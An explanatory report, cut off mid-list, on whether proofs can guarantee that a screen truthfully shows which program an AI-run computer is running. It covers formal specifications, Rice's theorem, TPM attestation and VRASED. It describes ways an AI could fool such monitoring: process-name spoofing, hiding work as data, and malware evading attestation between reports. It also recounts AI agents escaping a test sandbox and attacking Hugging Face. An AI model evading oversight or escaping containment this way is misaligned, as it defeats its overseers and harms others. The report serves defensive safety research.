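# Certifying which program an AI-run computer is running: a minimal safety guarantee and why it is hard to prove

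## The request: a screen that shows which program is running

Formal verification means using a machine-checked proof to show that a computer system meets an exact statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code. Since about 2022, some researchers have wanted to apply it to AI, so that a powerful AI could act only where a proof showed the action to be safe. Whether proofs can achieve this is disputed, and one modest request offers a test. An AI does useful work on a computer, and the computer's owner asks for a screen that truthfully shows which program the machine is running, whatever the AI does. This report calls this the display guarantee.

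The request comes from a 2023 comment by Fabien Roger on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss one another's ideas. He was commenting on a post about a plan by David Dalrymple, who hoped to use proofs to make very capable AI safe. Roger wanted a screen showing which Python program the machine was currently running, and asked what it would take to prove that an AI had not tampered with the display. He considered this a very minimal request, but would have been surprised if anyone managed to guarantee it soon.

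### Some terms, on one small machine

Suppose the owner's computer holds a file, total.py, with ten lines of Python that add up a column of expenses. The file is a program, a text that determines what the computer will do with each input. When the owner starts it, the computer sets aside some memory and begins to carry out the instructions. This running instance is called a process. If the owner starts total.py twice, the computer runs two processes of the same program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a list of processes, gives each one memory and turns on the processor, and decides which files and devices each may access. On an ordinary computer, a screen that shows what is running gets its information from the kernel's list.

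A mistake in the kernel could make the screen show the wrong program. Suppose the kernel stores each process's name in a slot with room for 64 letters, and the programmer forgot to check the name's length. The last 16 letters of an 80-letter name would then overwrite whatever is stored after the slot. If that is the next entry in the list, whoever chooses the first name can also choose what the screen shows for the second process. A program that copies the owner's private files could appear on the screen as total.py. Until the defenders learn of the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to repair it.

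The repair is a single short function. Call it clip. It takes the length *n* of the requested name and returns *n* if *n* is at most 64, and 64 otherwise, and the kernel then copies only that many letters. What the owner wants from clip fits on one line:

for every whole number *n* ≥ 0, clip(*n*) ≤ 64.

That line is a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the function must do. Cousot (2021), in *Abstract interpretation*, defines the term more generally. A program's semantics is a formal description of its executions, and a specification is a property this description should have, such as that every execution ends.

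A proof can show that clip returns at most 64 for every length, whereas testing a thousand lengths checks only those thousand. The proof needs only two cases. If *n* ≤ 64, clip returns *n*, which is at most 64. If *n* > 64, it returns 64.

For real software the cases can run into the thousands, and human readers lose track of them. So people write the proof in a language such as Lean and give it to a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The result is a machine-checked proof, and someone who relies on it has no need to read it. The security firm zkSecurity shows a typical case on its blog: a specification for an instruction that adds two 256-bit numbers, followed by 20 lines of Lean whose only purpose is to convince the checker. The blogger can more or less read such lines and suspects that the skill is becoming obsolete. The specification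 is another matter, since a person still has to judge whether it captures what the owner wanted. (Lean's users call its checker "the kernel", which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

The theorem about clip protects the screen only if several other things are true. The slot must have room for 64 letters. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, must have translated clip correctly. The processor must compare numbers correctly, and the proof checker must not have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. The trusted computing base is everything that must work for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself prove. Proving more things, such as the correctness of the compiler, can shrink this base but never eliminate it.

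### The plan under discussion

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published a first version of the plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Roger's comment was on a longer explanation by Kolly and Segerie, *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. Under the plan, people and AI assistants write a formal model of the world, a mathematical description of how the world changes in response to actions that is precise enough to support proofs. In the same formal language, they list things that must not happen. Developers then train an AI inside the model to find a strategy for some large task, and an automatic procedure searches for a proof that the strategy will, with high probability, avoid everything on the list. People examine the strategy and the proof before anyone uses the strategy. Other AIs may help with the search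 because, in Dalrymple's design, they can affect only how much computing the check takes, not whether its result is correct.

*Why I find Davidad's plan interesting* (2024) says that a guarantee of this kind is about as trustworthy as the model in which it was proved. To allow for errors in the model, Dalrymple proposes working with a large class of models at once and requiring the bound to hold even in the worst of them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, says that guarantees of physical safety need a model. A specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can express a few useful properties, but harm happens in the AI's surroundings, so the specification has to describe those too.

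Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple agreed all this would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but still expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Roger's comment criticized that comparison.

### Roger's questions and the reply

Roger did not understand what "a formal world model" meant, and used the screen to pin it down. If the owner is to rely on the screen, the model ought to detect any action by the AI that exploits a zero-day to falsify the display. Taken literally, this could mean that the model has to include every possible zero-day. Nobody could build such a model, because a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders have not found.

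A proof can avoid this problem because it can cover flaws that nobody has listed. The owner of the small machine could ask for a proof that no action by any process ever changes another process's entry in the list. This would rule out the overlong name and every other trick with the same effect. But the proof would have to cover the whole kernel and whatever the kernel runs on, so Roger next asked whether all the software and hardware must be formally verified. He also asked whether such a computer would be roughly as cheap as an ordinary one. If it would not, he saw a clear argument against the Large Hadron Collider estimate, because a model of the world would have to include all those computers, and there are a great many.

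Roger also suggested that Dalrymple's side might be claiming only that one could build a cautious and rather simple model, which would quickly return "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI did something the model did not explicitly cover. He thought the example would be useful in either case, as a good counterexample to the plan's main claims or as a way to find out what its supporters meant.

Another user, Paul W, answered in comments that LessWrong collects under *All of Paul W's Comments + Replies*. Paul W first noted that formal verification was already moving towards over-approximation. This kind of analysis covers every behaviour a program could show, but also includes some that it never shows. On the small machine, it might track only the range of possible lengths for a name. If it computes a range of 0 to 40, it can certify the copying step without examining individual runs. If it can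 only narrow the range to 0 to 100, it has to refuse, even when no name in practice is longer than 50. Such methods need less computing but fail to certify some safe programs.

Roger was slightly more hopeful after this, but wanted to know whether the field could deliver a codebase for testing and running AI that was guaranteed free of zero-days and could still compete with a regular one. Roger allowed a budget equal to the cost of the Large Hadron Collider, to cover both building the guarantees and any efficiency the verified code lost. Paul W, who claimed no expertise, thought such absolute guarantees were too hard at the time, especially for an arbitrarily complex AI, and turned to the cautious model instead. During training, one would reject and penalise any action unless the model was highly confident that the action did not exploit a zero-day. The AI should then learn to prefer simple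 actions that are easy to verify.

Paul W had two reservations about this guarantee. First, it would never reach 100 per cent, because the plan aims only to bound probabilities inside a model that may be inaccurate. Second, the owner wants more from the AI than an accurate screen. Otherwise, Paul W remarked, "a sponge would do", since a sponge never tampers with anything. The AI must also perform critical tasks, which is in tension with the demand that its actions be easy to check. Paul W said that how much one can ask for at once is a crucial and wide-open question.

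The reply changed how Roger saw the problem. Roger had been thinking of guarantees about states, which take a condition of the computer and bound how bad it is:

state → bound on badness.

With that form, someone has to show that the code contains no zero-day at all, since code with a hole in it may be catastrophically bad once nothing restricts what the AI does. Paul W's version bounds a state together with an action:

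(state, action) → bound on badness.

Here it is enough to show that the current action is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw, if there is one. The kernel with the 64-letter slot fails the first test because a dangerous name exists. Under the second, a checker could still approve starting a process called total.py, because its eight-character name fits in the slot.

Roger agreed that bounds on actions seemed easier to get, but remained doubtful. A method would have to prove that real interactions with a real codebase were harmless with high probability, while raising few enough false alarms for an AI to learn to work within it. Roger guessed that no method that could become competitive was on the horizon, but said this guess might be wrong. The prediction covers only formal methods that check the actions of an AI doing useful work, so a machine that does nothing, or a screen made trustworthy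 in some other way, would not be evidence against it.

In a later review under Kolly and Segerie's post, another researcher judged that the objection held up, and understood Dalrymple's position to be that everything on the computer would need formal verification. The reviewer wanted the plan's supporters to build minimal prototypes early, but expected these to fail and said many people would be very surprised if they succeeded.

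### Why a computer is the favourable case

Roger called computer systems "easy mode", with good reason. Engineers design a processor to follow a finite set of instructions and document what each one does in a manual. A program's text and inputs largely determine what it will do. So a formal model of a computer can start from documents its makers wrote, a starting point that models of a forest or a parliament lack.

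People on both sides of the wider dispute treat software this way. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple says that HACMS, a project the American defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s, showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, at least within the software domain. *Formal Verification is Overrated* harshly criticises a proposal to make companies prove that the DNA they synthesise is safe for humans, estimating that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But it broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified tools and software.

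Dalrymple's plan also needed the harder kind of guarantee. Its model was to extend from quantum chemistry upwards, and a commenter with years of practice in that field objected that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. People are even harder to model. Roger had no idea how to even start guaranteeing that an AI's words will not persuade people in ways they would have rejected beforehand. Dalrymple hoped that crude limits would often be enough. In Kolly and Segerie's example, one can protect a listener's hearing without any theory of music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Such a limit keeps the specification short, but the model must still predict how loud the sound will be.

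Besides being an easy first exercise, the screen bears directly on the plan. In a footnote to the 2022 version, davidad treats tampering with physical sensors as already ruled out by the check against the world model. A display of the running program is in effect a sensor pointed at a computer, and the AI in Roger's example has every opportunity to tamper with it.

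## What it means to know which program is running

Roger made his request in ordinary words. Before anyone can prove that a machine satisfies it, someone has to write it as a specification. Let *a* be everything the AI ever sends to the machine: each command, file and network message, in order. Let Run(*a*, *t*) be the set of programs executing at time *t* if the AI sends *a*, and Show(*a*, *t*) the set of programs on the screen at that time. A screen needs a moment to update, so it gets a fixed delay *d*. The display guarantee is then:

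for every input sequence *a* and every time *t*, Show(*a*, *t* + *d*) = Run(*a*, *t*).

The screen must list every running program and no others. This must hold at all times, so a screen that samples the machine once a second fails if a program starts and finishes between two samples.

The fixed delay makes a failure detectable. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the standard term "safety property" for a statement that some bad thing never happens, where any violation occurs at an identifiable point. Here the bad thing is a screen that is still wrong after the delay. If the screen only had to become correct eventually, no record, however long, could show that it had failed, because it might still do so later.

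Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "every input sequence", because the owner has to know every route by which the AI can reach the machine. In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents in an isolated environment that it had tested beforehand. As Kang and Kim recount, the agents escaped through the registry that supplied software packages, which was the only part of the environment with even limited internet access. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A correct proof covering every route except the registry would not have ruled out this escape.

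A machine that runs nothing and shows a blank screen satisfies the formula perfectly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, has a formal counterpart of Paul W's sponge, a "silent plan" that runs forever without doing anything visible. It never performs a forbidden action or leaks a secret, and it fails only the rule that every request must eventually get an answer. The display guarantee needs a similar condition:

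for every job on the owner's list, there is an input sequence *a* with which the AI gets the job done before its deadline.

The owner could time an ordinary computer on the same jobs and set each deadline to allow 20 per cent more time than it took. The specification would then include Roger's demand that the verified machine compete with a regular one.

### Name, bytes, source code or behaviour

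Both formulas leave the term "program" undefined. An owner who reads "total.py" on the screen may want to know the program's name, the exact bytes the machine is executing, the source code those bytes came from, or what the program does. An accurate answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

The name is the least informative meaning of "program". On Linux, monitoring tools can read each process's command line from a small file provided by the kernel. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)* (2026) describes it as "the command line that the process wants you to see", since a process may overwrite the text or point the kernel to different memory. A process can also change its short command name, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_comm(5)*. On the small machine with the 64-letter slot, a program that copied private files needed a kernel flaw to appear as total.py,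 whereas on Linux it can set that name itself. If "program" means the name, the screen is correct, but the owner has learned nothing about what is running.

Linux also provides a link to each process's executable file, as documented in *proc_pid_exe(5)* in the Linux man-pages. A hash of that file identifies its exact bytes regardless of the process's name, and many machines already record such hashes at start-up.

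However, identifying the executable doesn't answer Roger's question about which Python program was running. The processor executes the Python interpreter, a separate program that reads the script and carries out its instructions. The interpreter's bytes are the same whether the script adds up expenses or copies private files. A sample log entry in the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* lists the executable as /usr/bin/python3.10. The script, test/main.py, appears only in the process title, which Linux takes from a command line that the process can rewrite.

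IPE is a part of Linux that lets a file run only if it meets the owner's policy, for instance by having a valid signature. It cannot check a script that someone passes to an interpreter, because the kernel detects only a program reading a text file. Linux now lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script may run, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* explains that under the default settings the interpreter runs any script, whatever the result. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed hooks, now part of Python, that let outside tools monitor what the Python runtime is doing. Either feature could help the screen show the right script, but only if the interpreter reports every script it runs, so the interpreter becomes part of the trusted computing base.

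Some programs also generate new machine instructions while they run, such as just-in-time compilers, which translate parts of a program into faster code. IPE cannot verify this code either, because there is no file to compare it with. The owner could instead define the program as the generator plus all its inputs, since together they normally determine what it generates. But then spreadsheet formulas and the text someone types into a chatbot would also count as parts of a program. A specification about bytes has to separate instructions from data, and an AI that wanted to hide its work could encode it as data.

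IPE works best on devices with one fixed job, such as a network firewall, where the owner builds and supplies all the software. The Linux kernel documentation describes IPE as "a long-way off" for ordinary computers. One reason is that most Linux software comes in signed packages, but the files inside them tend to be unsigned.

Source code is the form of a program that a person can read. For a Python script, the source and the bytes are the same. For a compiled program, the owner can compile the source again and check that the result matches the bytes on the machine. This check makes the compiler part of the trusted computing base.

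Now suppose an AI agent writes and runs a new program every minute, or 1,440 a day, and the computer's owner wants to know what each one will do. The agent makes up the programs' names. The hashes can all be correct, but each is new, so the owner can't look it up in a list of known programs. The owner could in principle read the source code, but nobody is going to read that many programs every day.

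The gap is wider for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training has adjusted. A hash of the weights distinguishes the network from every altered copy, which helps in checking which model a server runs, but it gives no information about how the network will behave. The weights also have no source code in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training program, and reading those would not be enough to determine the network's behaviour.

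Analysing the weights is hard too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once. Deciding whether such a network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method can decide this in every case. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) finds that even simplified versions of the task of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so simplifying the task does not necessarily make it manageable.

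### The AI as user, administrator or author

How much must be proved also depends on what the AI is allowed to do to the machine. If the AI is an ordinary user, it can start programs and make requests to the kernel, but it isn't allowed to change the kernel or the software that draws the screen. As long as the screen does not rely on names that processes choose, the AI can falsify the display only by exploiting a flaw. A proof that no sequence of ordinary requests ever corrupts the kernel's list would establish most of the guarantee.

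On an ordinary computer, an administrator can install a different display program or load new code into the kernel without exploiting any flaw, so the guarantee is plainly false when an AI is the administrator. To restore it, the owner has to put something beyond the administrator's reach. IPE, for example, accepts a new policy only if it is signed with a trusted key, so an attacker with full administrator rights cannot install a policy that allows everything. Version numbers prevent the attacker from bringing back an older, weaker policy. The owner would have to keep the signing key where the AI cannot use it. Even then, IPE does not protect against an attack on the kernel itself.

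If the AI wrote the software, signatures no longer help, because the AI's own work is what the owner is signing. The Linux kernel documentation excludes malicious developers who hold a signing certificate from the threats that IPE addresses. The owner can no longer treat the operating system as given, so the specification has to cover every system *M* that the AI might deliver:

for every system *M* that the owner's check accepts, every *a* and every *t*, Show(*M*, *a*, *t* + *d*) = Run(*M*, *a*, *t*).

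The safety guarantee depends on checking the proof correctly. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would let an AI write both the code and the proof that the code is safe, but never the proof checker.

An AI that wrote the system may also revise it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models revision as a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. For rules that can break a safety property, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will keep it, so a certificate for one version does not carry over to the next. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This seems too strong for the display guarantee. A machine could be built to start only revisions that come with their own proof, and then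 nobody would have to predict future revisions. The drawback is that the machine keeps running the old version whenever the AI fails to find a proof.

### Rice's theorem

Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, shows that no check can accept every safe system and reject every unsafe one.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure H always gave the right answer. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

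Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program returns for which inputs. For any such property, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof turns a procedure for the property into a procedure for the halting problem. Suppose C decides the property, and consider a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property, which C decides equally well.) Pick any program *q* that has the property. To find out whether a program *p* stops on an input *i*, write a new program *r* that does the following with its own input *n*:

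1. Run *p* on *i* and discard the result.
2. Run *q* on *n* and return the result.

If *p* stops on *i*, then *r* returns what *q* returns, so it has the property. If *p* runs forever on *i*, then *r* never reaches the second step and behaves like the program that never stops, so it lacks the property. C could therefore determine whether *p* stops on *i* by reading *r*, without running it. Since no procedure can determine this for every *p* and *i*, C cannot exist.

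Rice's theorem as stated covers only a program's outputs, but copying a private file happens during a run. Kang and Kim therefore apply the same construction directly to such events. A program that first simulates *p* on *i* and then copies the owner's files is harmless exactly if *p* never stops on *i*. Pérez-Acle gives a more vivid example, a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

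The theorem does not apply to a program's bytes, because they are not part of its behaviour. Adding a comment to total.py changes its bytes but not its output. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same exception for structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. A machine can check whether two files are identical by comparing them byte by byte, which always finishes. Recompiling source code and comparing the result also finishes, provided the compiler does. But no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike.

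A machine can always determine whether a given file is identical to a known one. But a guarantee that its screen will always show the right hash is a claim about behaviour, even if the screen shows only hashes, because it depends on how the machine's software responds to every input sequence. If an AI may deliver any operating system, no procedure can determine for every possible system whether the screen will always show the right hash.

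Kang and Kim accept that someone could in principle examine every state of a real computer, since its memory is finite, but they argue that nobody could do so in practice. Even one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Limiting how long programs can run helps little. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers well before the time limit is wrong about some such program, so a checker that is always right takes roughly as long as running the program.

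Programs like this are rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every unsafe one the study could identify. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is ordinary mistakes, but much less so if the programs come from an AI that knows how the checker works.

### Omohundro's reply

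Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe AI, answered the halting-problem objection in an online discussion. He wrote that engineers don't need to be able to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that the impossibility applies to arbitrary AI models, so developers should build in guarantees from the start.

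This is correct as a reply to Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but one can still prove a fact about a particular program. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which relies on an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, remains true after every step, and rules out the bad event. For the screen, the invariant might be that each entry in the kernel's list holds the hash of the bytes the kernel loaded for that process. It holds at start-up because the list is empty. If every kernel operation preserves it and the screen copies the list correctly, we can conclude, without following individual runs, that the screen never shows the wrong hash.

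The length of such a proof depends on how the system is designed. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. That is true in principle, but for a badly designed system the only proof might be a list of all its states. If the engineers let only one routine write to the kernel's list, and can prove that the rest of the system cannot change it, most of the proof concerns that routine.

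The reply still has a serious drawback, because a check that accepts only programs it can prove safe must reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that searches for its own approval and does the forbidden thing if it finds it. A checker that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, so the program never does the forbidden thing and is therefore safe. In practice, safe programs are rejected for simpler reasons. The Linux verifier for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel, rejects any extension it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle also tested a very crude check on small artificial machines, which accepted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The check accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

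The reply also doesn't apply to most existing software, because its makers did not design it for proof. Omohundro expected that replacing it with verified software would be very challenging, and that older systems would be vulnerable in the meantime. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. On such a machine, the agent that writes a program every minute would also have to write a proof every minute.

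Tegmark and Omohundro's largest concession is that they expect powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily. They hope that AI can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Until someone can do this for a capable model, proofs can cover only the software around the AI, not the AI itself.

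That does not undermine the display guarantee, which requires a correct screen whatever the AI does. Another advantage is that proving the guarantee requires a model of only one machine, which the owner can choose. In the same discussion, a supporter of proof-carrying code pointed out that one can prove a program free of certain bugs, but asked how anyone could prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. That proof would also require a model of the other server.

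## Measuring software at start-up and reporting it to others

A machine can compare a file with a known one, but the program that makes the comparison is also a file on the machine. If the AI has replaced that program, the comparison is worthless, and adding a second program to check the first doesn't help because the AI could replace that one too. Engineers avoid this problem by starting at power-on with a small piece of code that software cannot change. Each program, beginning with that code, hashes the next one before running it. Engineers call each of these hashes a measurement.

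### From power-on to a signed report

Suppose the owner's machine starts up in three stages. The boot loader finds the kernel on the disk and loads it, the kernel takes control of the machine, and a display program draws the screen. Start-up then goes as follows:

1. The fixed code hashes the boot loader, sends the hash to a separate security chip and starts the boot loader.
2. The boot loader hashes the kernel, sends the hash to the chip and starts the kernel.
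3. The kernel hashes the display program, sends the hash to the chip and starts the display program.

On most PCs the chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which follows the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019). It has a small set of registers, each with room for one hash, and it folds every measurement into a register by the rule:

new = H(old || measurement).

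Here H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. Software can send the chip further measurements, but it cannot set the register to a value of its choice. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows the effect. The register starts at 0, and each new value is the last three digits of 31 × old value + measurement. The right-hand columns show the same start-up after someone has altered the kernel.

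| Stage | Measurement | Register | Measurement, kernel altered | Register, kernel altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 087 | 859 | 530 | 302 |
| Display program | 655 | 284 | 655 | 017 |

An owner who expects 284 and gets 017 can tell that something has changed, even though the display program is the same. The altered kernel cannot stop its own hash from reaching the chip, because the genuine boot loader sent it before the kernel ran. But the kernel can send a false measurement for the third stage. Under the toy rule, sending 922 instead of 655 would bring the register back to 284. Real chips use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

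The owner can check the machine from another device, say a phone that the AI cannot reach. The phone sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and the register's contents with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the phone checks the signature. The signed report is called an attestation. Without the random number, an altered machine could send a report it had saved before the alteration.

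The final register value doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The phone recomputes the register from the log and compares the result with the signed value. The log needs no signature because a falsified log would give a different result.

Real logs are much longer than three entries. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 events across eleven registers for one start-up of an Ubuntu machine. The phone needs the expected values, which change with every update. What each register records also varies between machines. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes coreboot, an open-source replacement for a PC's built-in start-up software, in which one register records whether the machine is in developer or recovery mode and another records the hardware's identity.

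This procedure is called measured boot. It records whatever software starts but does not block any of it. With the altered kernel, the machine would start normally and only the phone would show a problem. In secure boot, by contrast, each stage checks the next one's signature and halts if it is invalid. Secure boot needs no phone, but it accepts any signed version, including an old kernel with a known flaw, unless someone has revoked that version. A machine can use both, but measured boot is closer to the display guarantee because the owner wants to know which program is running, not merely that somebody approved it.

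### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a chip with the right key has received certain measurements since the machine last started, assuming that nobody has extracted the key by physically attacking the chip. If the fixed code and every stage that took a measurement worked correctly, the measurements are the hashes of the bytes that the machine loaded. The report does not prove that those bytes match source code that the owner has read.

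The report does not show that the bytes are free of flaws, since even the kernel with the 64-letter slot has a correct hash. It also does not show that the machine is still behaving as those bytes prescribe. When a process with an 80-letter name overwrites the next entry in the kernel's list, it changes the kernel's data but not the file that the boot loader measured. The register stays the same, so the phone would still approve a machine whose screen was wrong.

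The machine checks the kernel at start-up but may keep using it for months, and an attacker can tamper with it at any point during that time. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Start-up measurements also leave out programs that start later, unless the kernel keeps measuring new programs. For the agent that writes a new program every minute, the log would then grow by one entry a minute.

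The phone accepts a TPM's report because of its digital signature, so anyone who could forge the signature could make an altered machine look genuine. Replacing a weak signature scheme may also mean replacing hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that hardware roots of trust, the components where such reports start, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The quantum attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 does not make forgery practical. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported no immediate threat to existing cryptography, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards for resisting quantum computers. The signatures in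 today's chips still may not stay secure. In CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, a British cybersecurity official confirms, without giving details, a "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, though Britain sees no immediate and widespread threat from recent AI advances.

### A machine-checked proof for a very small computer

The code that produces a report can have bugs. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) built VRASED, which they believe was the first attestation system with a formally verified design and implementation. They built it for the MSP430, a cheap microcontroller used in cars and utility meters. The MSP430 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory and usually runs its software without an operating system.

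A dedicated security chip would be too expensive for such a device, so VRASED uses a short program in read-only memory and a small hardware monitor. The device shares a secret key *K* with the verifier, the party that asks for reports. When the verifier sends a random challenge, the program computes:

report = HMAC(KDF(*K*, challenge), memory).

KDF derives a one-time key from *K* and the challenge. HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key. VRASED therefore needs no digital signature, but each verifier has to hold the device's secret, *K*.

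The proof assumes an attacker may control all software on the device except the attestation program. It requires seven properties, three of which protect the key. Only the attestation program may read the key, no trace of the key may remain in ordinary memory after the program runs, and a reset must not expose the program's working data. The other four concern the program itself, which must compute the right result, stay unaltered, run without interruption, and always run from its first instruction to its last. Without the last property, an attacker could jump into the middle of the program and might use fragments of it, which can read the key, to forge a report.

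The monitor watches seven signals from the processor, such as the address of the current instruction, and resets the device as soon as something breaks a rule. In words, the rule for reading the key is:

always: if the current instruction is outside the attestation program and the processor is reading from the key's addresses, reset.

The researchers wrote ten such rules in a formal language and checked them with a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach. A whole computer has far too many states for this, as Kang and Kim's number for one kilobyte of memory shows, but the monitor has few. Checking all the rules took about 0.3 seconds on a desktop computer. The researchers used code for the keyed hash that others had already verified. They then proved that the parts together give two guarantees. The first is that a report reflects the memory as it was when the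 attestation program started. The second is that, unless HMAC itself is broken, an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid report for memory contents that the device does not have.

All this took little extra hardware and memory. The monitor took 434 lines of hardware code according to the first paper, and 474 or 481 according to later ones. It added about 6 per cent to the processor's logic cells, and the system reserves 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory and 2.3 kilobytes of working memory. Measuring 4 kilobytes takes 0.45 seconds at 8 megahertz, and nothing else can run during that time.

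The work also exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design without a proof. A command to disable interrupts takes effect after a short delay, during which an attacker could get at the secret key. SMART's designers had assumed that the command takes effect instantly.

VRASED's proof covers the monitor but not the processor, which the researchers assume follows its documentation. They also trust an ordinary compiler, because no verified one existed for this chip, and exclude physical attacks. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) studied VRASED and Sancus, another attestation design, and demonstrated attacks that exploit differences between the implementations and the models used in the proofs. Such differences are a serious concern for the display guarantee, because there is far more room for them in a PC than in a chip with 64 kilobytes.

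### Changes between two reports

Even a perfect report describes the memory only at one moment. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. An attacker can replace a sensor's software, send false readings until just before the next report is due, and then restore the original. Unannounced requests don't help much, because malware that detects a request can erase itself before the measurement begins.

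One response is to have the device measure itself repeatedly. By VRASED's figures, a device that measured 4 kilobytes once a second would spend 45 per cent of its time measuring, and malware would still have about half a second between measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that measuring often enough to close the gap could leave the device's legitimate programs too little processor time.

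Their own solution, RATA, has the hardware record the last change to program memory, in a place that software cannot write to. The next report includes the record. If the device has a secure clock, the record is simply the time of the change. If not, the hardware uses the verifier's random challenges as a substitute:

1. When program memory changes, the hardware notes that a change has occurred.
2. When the next genuine request arrives, the hardware stores that request's challenge as the record.
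3. As long as nothing else changes, later reports contain the same old challenge.

If Friday's report contains Monday's challenge, the verifier can conclude that the program has not changed since Monday's request. The device must check that each request is genuine, because otherwise malware could change the program and then send the device Monday's challenge again.

RATA adds less than 5 per cent to the size of the unmodified chip's logic and reduces the computation needed for most reports. If the program has not changed, the device can measure the 32-byte record instead of the whole program memory, which is about ten times faster when that memory is 4 kilobytes.

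This works well for a sensor that runs the same software for years. On a machine where an AI writes and runs a new program every minute, the record would always show a recent change. RATA also assumes that the processor can execute instructions only from program memory, but a just-in-time compiler turns data into instructions. *CASU* (2022) is stricter and uses VRASED to check an update against a token from the verifier before installing it. That could keep unapproved programs off the machine, but someone would have to approve each new program.

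### Proving that the code ran

An accurate measurement of total.py in memory does not show that the machine ever ran it. SMART tries to solve this by measuring a program and then jumping to its first instruction. But malware could interrupt the program immediately after the jump and never let it resume.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, reversed the order, so that the device runs the program first and measures it afterwards. Their design, now called APEX, extends VRASED with a one-bit flag that only the hardware can write. The flag becomes 1 when the program starts at its first instruction. It returns to 0 if any of the following happens before the report is complete:

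- the program leaves its own code before its last instruction, or an interrupt occurs while it runs;
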